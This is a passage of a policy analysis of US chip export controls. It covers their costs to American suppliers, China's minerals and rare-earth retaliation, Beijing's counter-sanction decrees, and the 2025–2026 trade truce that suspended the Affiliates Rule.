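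The abnormal losses came to $130 billion of market value, or $857 million for the average affected supplier, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Have Real Costs for U.S. Companies, Report Finds*, which implies about 150 suppliers. The suppliers' profits, employment and bank loans also fell. They stopped selling to the restricted customers, as the government intended, but struggled to find new customers in the United States or friendly countries. The first version of the study by Crosignani and others found that suppliers also became more likely to drop unrestricted Chinese customers. Part of the cost therefore comes from companies' caution about customers that might pass goods to restricted ones.

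The data behind the $130 billion figure go back further than the recent chip rules and cover more than those rules. Commentators still often quote it as the cost of the chip rules, as CEPA's *US China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis* does. A chart of affected suppliers in Liberty Street Economics' *The Anatomy of Export Controls*, the New York Fed's summary of the study, includes 2016, six years before the first chip rules. The figure is also a one-time loss to shareholders, not an annual loss to the economy. An investor who wants a return of 8% a year would pay $130 billion for a permanent profit of about $10 billion a year, so investors seem to have expected annual losses of about that much.

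The fall in share prices may overstate the lost profits, because investors pay less for a riskier share even if they expect the same profit from it, and selling by funds can push the price down further. *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, a New York Fed paper by Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli from November 2025, found that mutual funds holding the affected shares had lower and more volatile returns, and that their managers then sold shares in companies that export to China.

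Figures from company accounts, such as Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge for the H20, are more certain but cover less. The largest published figures for companies in allied countries are forecasts, such as the $9 billion of ASML sales that the MATCH Act might put at risk.

### Why research spending can hold up when share prices fall

*Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, a study of thirty firms by the think tank CSIS, found no damage to innovation from the recent chip controls. CSIS relied on indicators such as research spending because, it acknowledges, a company's capacity to innovate is harder for outsiders to judge than its revenue or market value.

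This result is consistent with the Fed study. A share price reflects the profits investors expect over many years and can change in a day, while a research budget covers one year. Managers have good reason to protect that budget, because a chip company that stops developing new products will soon lose sales. They can cut dividends or borrow instead. The companies also differ. A large chip designer can replace Chinese sales with orders from American data centres, but a small supplier that loses both its customer and its bank loan may have to cut spending everywhere, including research.

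The two methods also use different baselines. Suppose a company's research spending rises from $10 billion to $13 billion, but would have reached $14 billion without the controls. Anyone looking for a fall in spending will find no harm, even though the company spent $1 billion less on research than it otherwise would have. The harm may also come later. CSIS itself warns in *Balancing the Ledger* that losing market share could undermine American competitiveness over time.

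ITIF, which opposes broad controls, has modelled a much more extreme case, in which American companies stop selling chips to China altogether. *Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025) estimates that they would lose about $77 billion of sales in the first year. In the model, their research spending falls by 24%, or $14 billion, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Semiconductor Export Controls*. American companies have about half of a world market worth $631 billion, so $77 billion is also about 24% of their sales, and the model seems to assume that research falls in proportion to revenue. CSIS found no evidence of such a link, though the sales lost so far are much smaller than $77 billion.

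Long estimates that South Korean companies would take $21 billion of the lost sales, European Union companies $15 billion, Taiwanese companies $14 billion and Japanese companies $12 billion, together about 80%. Mainland Chinese companies would take $9 billion, about 12%. On these figures, American companies would lose more sales to competitors in allied countries that do not adopt the same controls than to Chinese rivals. But the model starts from existing market shares, so it probably understates Chinese gains if Beijing steers orders to domestic firms.

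Lost sales are also an incomplete measure of cost, because a buyer may learn from what it buys. A CSIS paper quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Researcher Export Controls Should Make China Tech Goals as Expensive and Complicated* (2024) imagines the United States freely selling nuclear submarines to China. American shipyards would earn large profits for a while, but China would copy the submarines as fast as it could.

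### Gallium, germanium and antimony

China had required licences to export gallium and germanium since August 2023 and antimony since September 2024. On 3 December 2024, the day after BIS restricted HBM and listed 140 organisations, the Chinese Commerce Ministry banned exports of all three to the United States in principle, along with superhard materials such as synthetic diamond. It also ordered stricter checks on graphite exports and banned exports of any dual-use item, meaning one with both civilian and military uses, to American military users.

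Manufacturers use gallium, graphite and antimony in chips, satellites and weapons. China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80% of its natural graphite and 36% of its mined antimony, according to US government estimates for 2025 cited in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Chinese gallium is therefore much harder to replace than Chinese antimony.

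### The rare-earth rules of 2025

Rare earths are 17 metals used in small amounts in many products, above all in strong magnets for motors and missiles. In April 2025 China began licensing exports of seven of them in response to Trump's tariffs. On 9 October, ten days after BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, China announced controls on more of the metals and on foreign-made goods in which Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the value. China was claiming authority over trade between other countries in goods with Chinese content, much as the United States does with goods that use American technology.

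Beijing suspended the October rules a month later as part of a truce. American buyers still have trouble because rare-earth shipments remain far below their level before the trade war escalated, according to *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* (2026), a Reuters analysis reposted by HeadTopics.

### Decrees that penalise obedience to foreign law

China has been adopting legal measures against foreign sanctions since 2020. *Caught In The Crossfire* (2026), a summary by the law firm Jones Day, cites a blacklist of "unreliable" foreign companies in 2020, blocking rules and an anti-sanctions law in 2021, and detailed regulations in 2025. On 7 April 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, added two decrees.

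Decree 835, the rule the Dutch trade minister criticised, targets foreign extraterritorial measures. The Ministry of Justice decides whether a foreign measure is improper based on whether it conforms with international law, how closely the foreign state is connected with the conduct it regulates, and the harm to China. The ministry can then order companies not to comply. A company that complies anyway may be put on a Malicious Entity List and face fines, frozen assets or a ban on transferring data. Chinese companies harmed by a measure can also sue those who enforce it, according to Xinhua.

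Under Decree 834, which covers supply chains, a company that ends a contract with a Chinese supplier to obey foreign sanctions may face an investigation and countermeasures (Mondaq, *Two Regulations, One Direction*, 2026). The decree also makes ordinary supplier checks riskier where they breach existing Chinese data or security laws, though it doesn't ban them.

Both decrees could leave companies unable to comply with both American and Chinese law. If an American toolmaker services an advanced SMIC factory without a licence, BIS can fine it up to twice the value of the transaction. If it refuses after the Ministry of Justice has ordered companies to ignore the BIS rule, it could lose its assets in China. A data centre in Malaysia that turns away Chinese customers because of the November 2026 rule might face a similar conflict if it has business in China, since Beijing also claims jurisdiction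 over conduct abroad.

On 30 November 2026 the US State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the US Trade Representative warned American companies about these two decrees and four others. Of those four, Decree 842 is the most relevant to chips. It lets Chinese companies challenge the legal protection of foreign chip designs, and lets the state license a design without its owner's consent in a national emergency, according to China Money Network's *China Decrees Put American Companies at Greater Risk, U.S. Warns* (2026). The other three cover outbound investment and technology transfers, critical minerals, and border controls, including bans on leaving China.

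The agencies said the risks "are not hypothetical", according to Tulsa Today's *Risk to Businesses in China* (2026), but they cited no case of Beijing using Decree 835 to punish a company for obeying an American chip rule. Beijing's two uses of the decree, in May and August 2026, concerned European Union investigations of foreign subsidies to Nuctech, which makes security scanners, and the online retailer JD.com.

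### The Affiliates Rule and the truce

The Affiliates Rule gave Washington something to trade for the rare earths. Under the rule, BIS adds up listed owners' stakes, so an unlisted company is restricted if one listed party owns 30% of it and another owns 20%. The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) points out that control alone doesn't count, so a company isn't automatically covered if a listed party appoints its board but owns only 49% of it.

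The rule changes little for AI chips, because a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries already need a licence under the headquarters condition. It matters more for tools and ordinary components. A subsidiary is also subject to the strictest terms that apply to any of its owners, including any foreign direct product rule.

Trump and Xi reached a deal in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year and Beijing suspended its October rare-earth rules, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). That November Beijing also suspended its export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, but kept its ban on exports to American military users.

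In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two governments had extended the truce by two months. BIS then extended the suspension of the Affiliates Rule. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that the agency gave no substantive reason and left the public comments on the rule for later. BIS has not repealed or changed the rule, which will take effect again when the suspension ends unless the agency acts.

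| Date | What expires |
|---|---|
| 10 January 2027 | The trade truce, including tariff relief; the American suspension of the Affiliates Rule; China's suspension of its October 2025 rare-earth rules |
| 27 January 2027 | China's suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, and of its stricter checks on graphite |

The 17-day gap between the two dates is useful to Beijing. If the truce collapses on 10 January, China can wait to see what Washington does, then let the minerals ban return without announcing a new measure.

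### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the day the American rule on rented computing took effect. According to China's account, they agreed to cooperate more on AI and drug control and to draw up an action plan for the "constructive relationship of strategic stability" they had announced in May. The account did not mention the truce or rare earths. HeadTopics reports that Trump made few concrete gains from his three meetings with Xi that year.

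China's Commerce Ministry extended the suspension of the minerals ban on 24 November, although it had said two days earlier that the rule departed from the two leaders' understandings. Trump had just helped bring Huang back as Nvidia's chief executive, but The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* found no evidence that the two decisions were connected. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, told the newspaper's source that China was being patient and still had "many options". The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

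### Whether a control that is for sale still protects security

Critics see the truce as proof that the controls have become a trading instrument. Miller & Chevalier say that since the start of 2025 the government has used export controls more as a foreign policy tool than for national security. BIS wrote the Affiliates Rule to stop listed companies from buying through subsidiaries, but the government suspended it in return for minerals and by January will have left that gap open for 14 months. Beijing has also learned that it can get an American rule suspended by restricting minerals, which gives it a reason to restrict them again.

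Supporters of bargaining answer that a country would not give anything up to remove a rule that did it no harm. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that China needs to stop "this spiral of additional export controls". Washington has also tightened its rules during the truce without, so far, losing access to the minerals.

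This shows that the controls hurt China, but not that they protect the United States, because a government will make concessions to remove any measure that costs it money. Washington also gained little from the exchange, since China's October 2025 rules were largely a response to the measure that Washington then suspended. The lasting gain was the pause in China's older minerals ban, which was itself retaliation for chip controls.

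The controls that officials refuse to trade are better evidence of a security purpose. The government has bargained over the Affiliates Rule and sales of the H20, but it has kept the controls that most restrict China's own production of AI chips. The HBM controls, which China asked Washington to relax in 2025, remain in force, and so do the main limits on chipmaking tools. If the government traded those away for minerals or farm purchases, the critics would be right about the whole policy.

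### What would show that the cost exceeds the gain

The controls' costs are measured in dollars, while their benefits are measured in months of delay to China. The Fed study might suggest that the controls cost American companies about $10 billion a year, or roughly 1% of the American defence budget. That would be worth paying for a delay that kept China from a decisive military capability, but not for two or three months that changed nothing. Economic studies can't settle which of these describes the controls, but some evidence would raise the estimated cost enough to matter in either case.

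- **Research.** Economists could compare chip companies that sold a lot to China before October 2022 with similar companies that sold little there. If research spending has since grown more slowly at the companies that depended on China, and the gap keeps widening, the controls are harming innovation even if total spending is rising. They would need to separate out the AI boom, which has enriched some of the most exposed companies, above all Nvidia.
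- **Lost customers.** If Chinese suppliers have taken much more of the lost business than the 12% in Long's model, and keep it when American companies may sell again, the loss is permanent and strengthens a rival.
- **Minerals.** The Defense Department and manufacturers know how often production has stopped for lack of gallium or rare earths, and how long it takes to find other suppliers. If shortages have delayed more American weapons than the chip rules have delayed Chinese ones, the controls have failed by the military standard that BIS set for them.
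- **Decree 835.** A first penalty against a company for obeying a chip rule would show how many others then leave China, or quietly stop complying with American law.

The January deadlines should provide some of this evidence. If China lets the minerals ban return and American factories keep running on stocks and other suppliers, Beijing's retaliation does less harm than Washington feared in 2025. If factories stop, or Washington relaxes the HBM or tool controls to keep them running, the ban will have deprived the United States of part of the security benefit that the controls were meant to provide.
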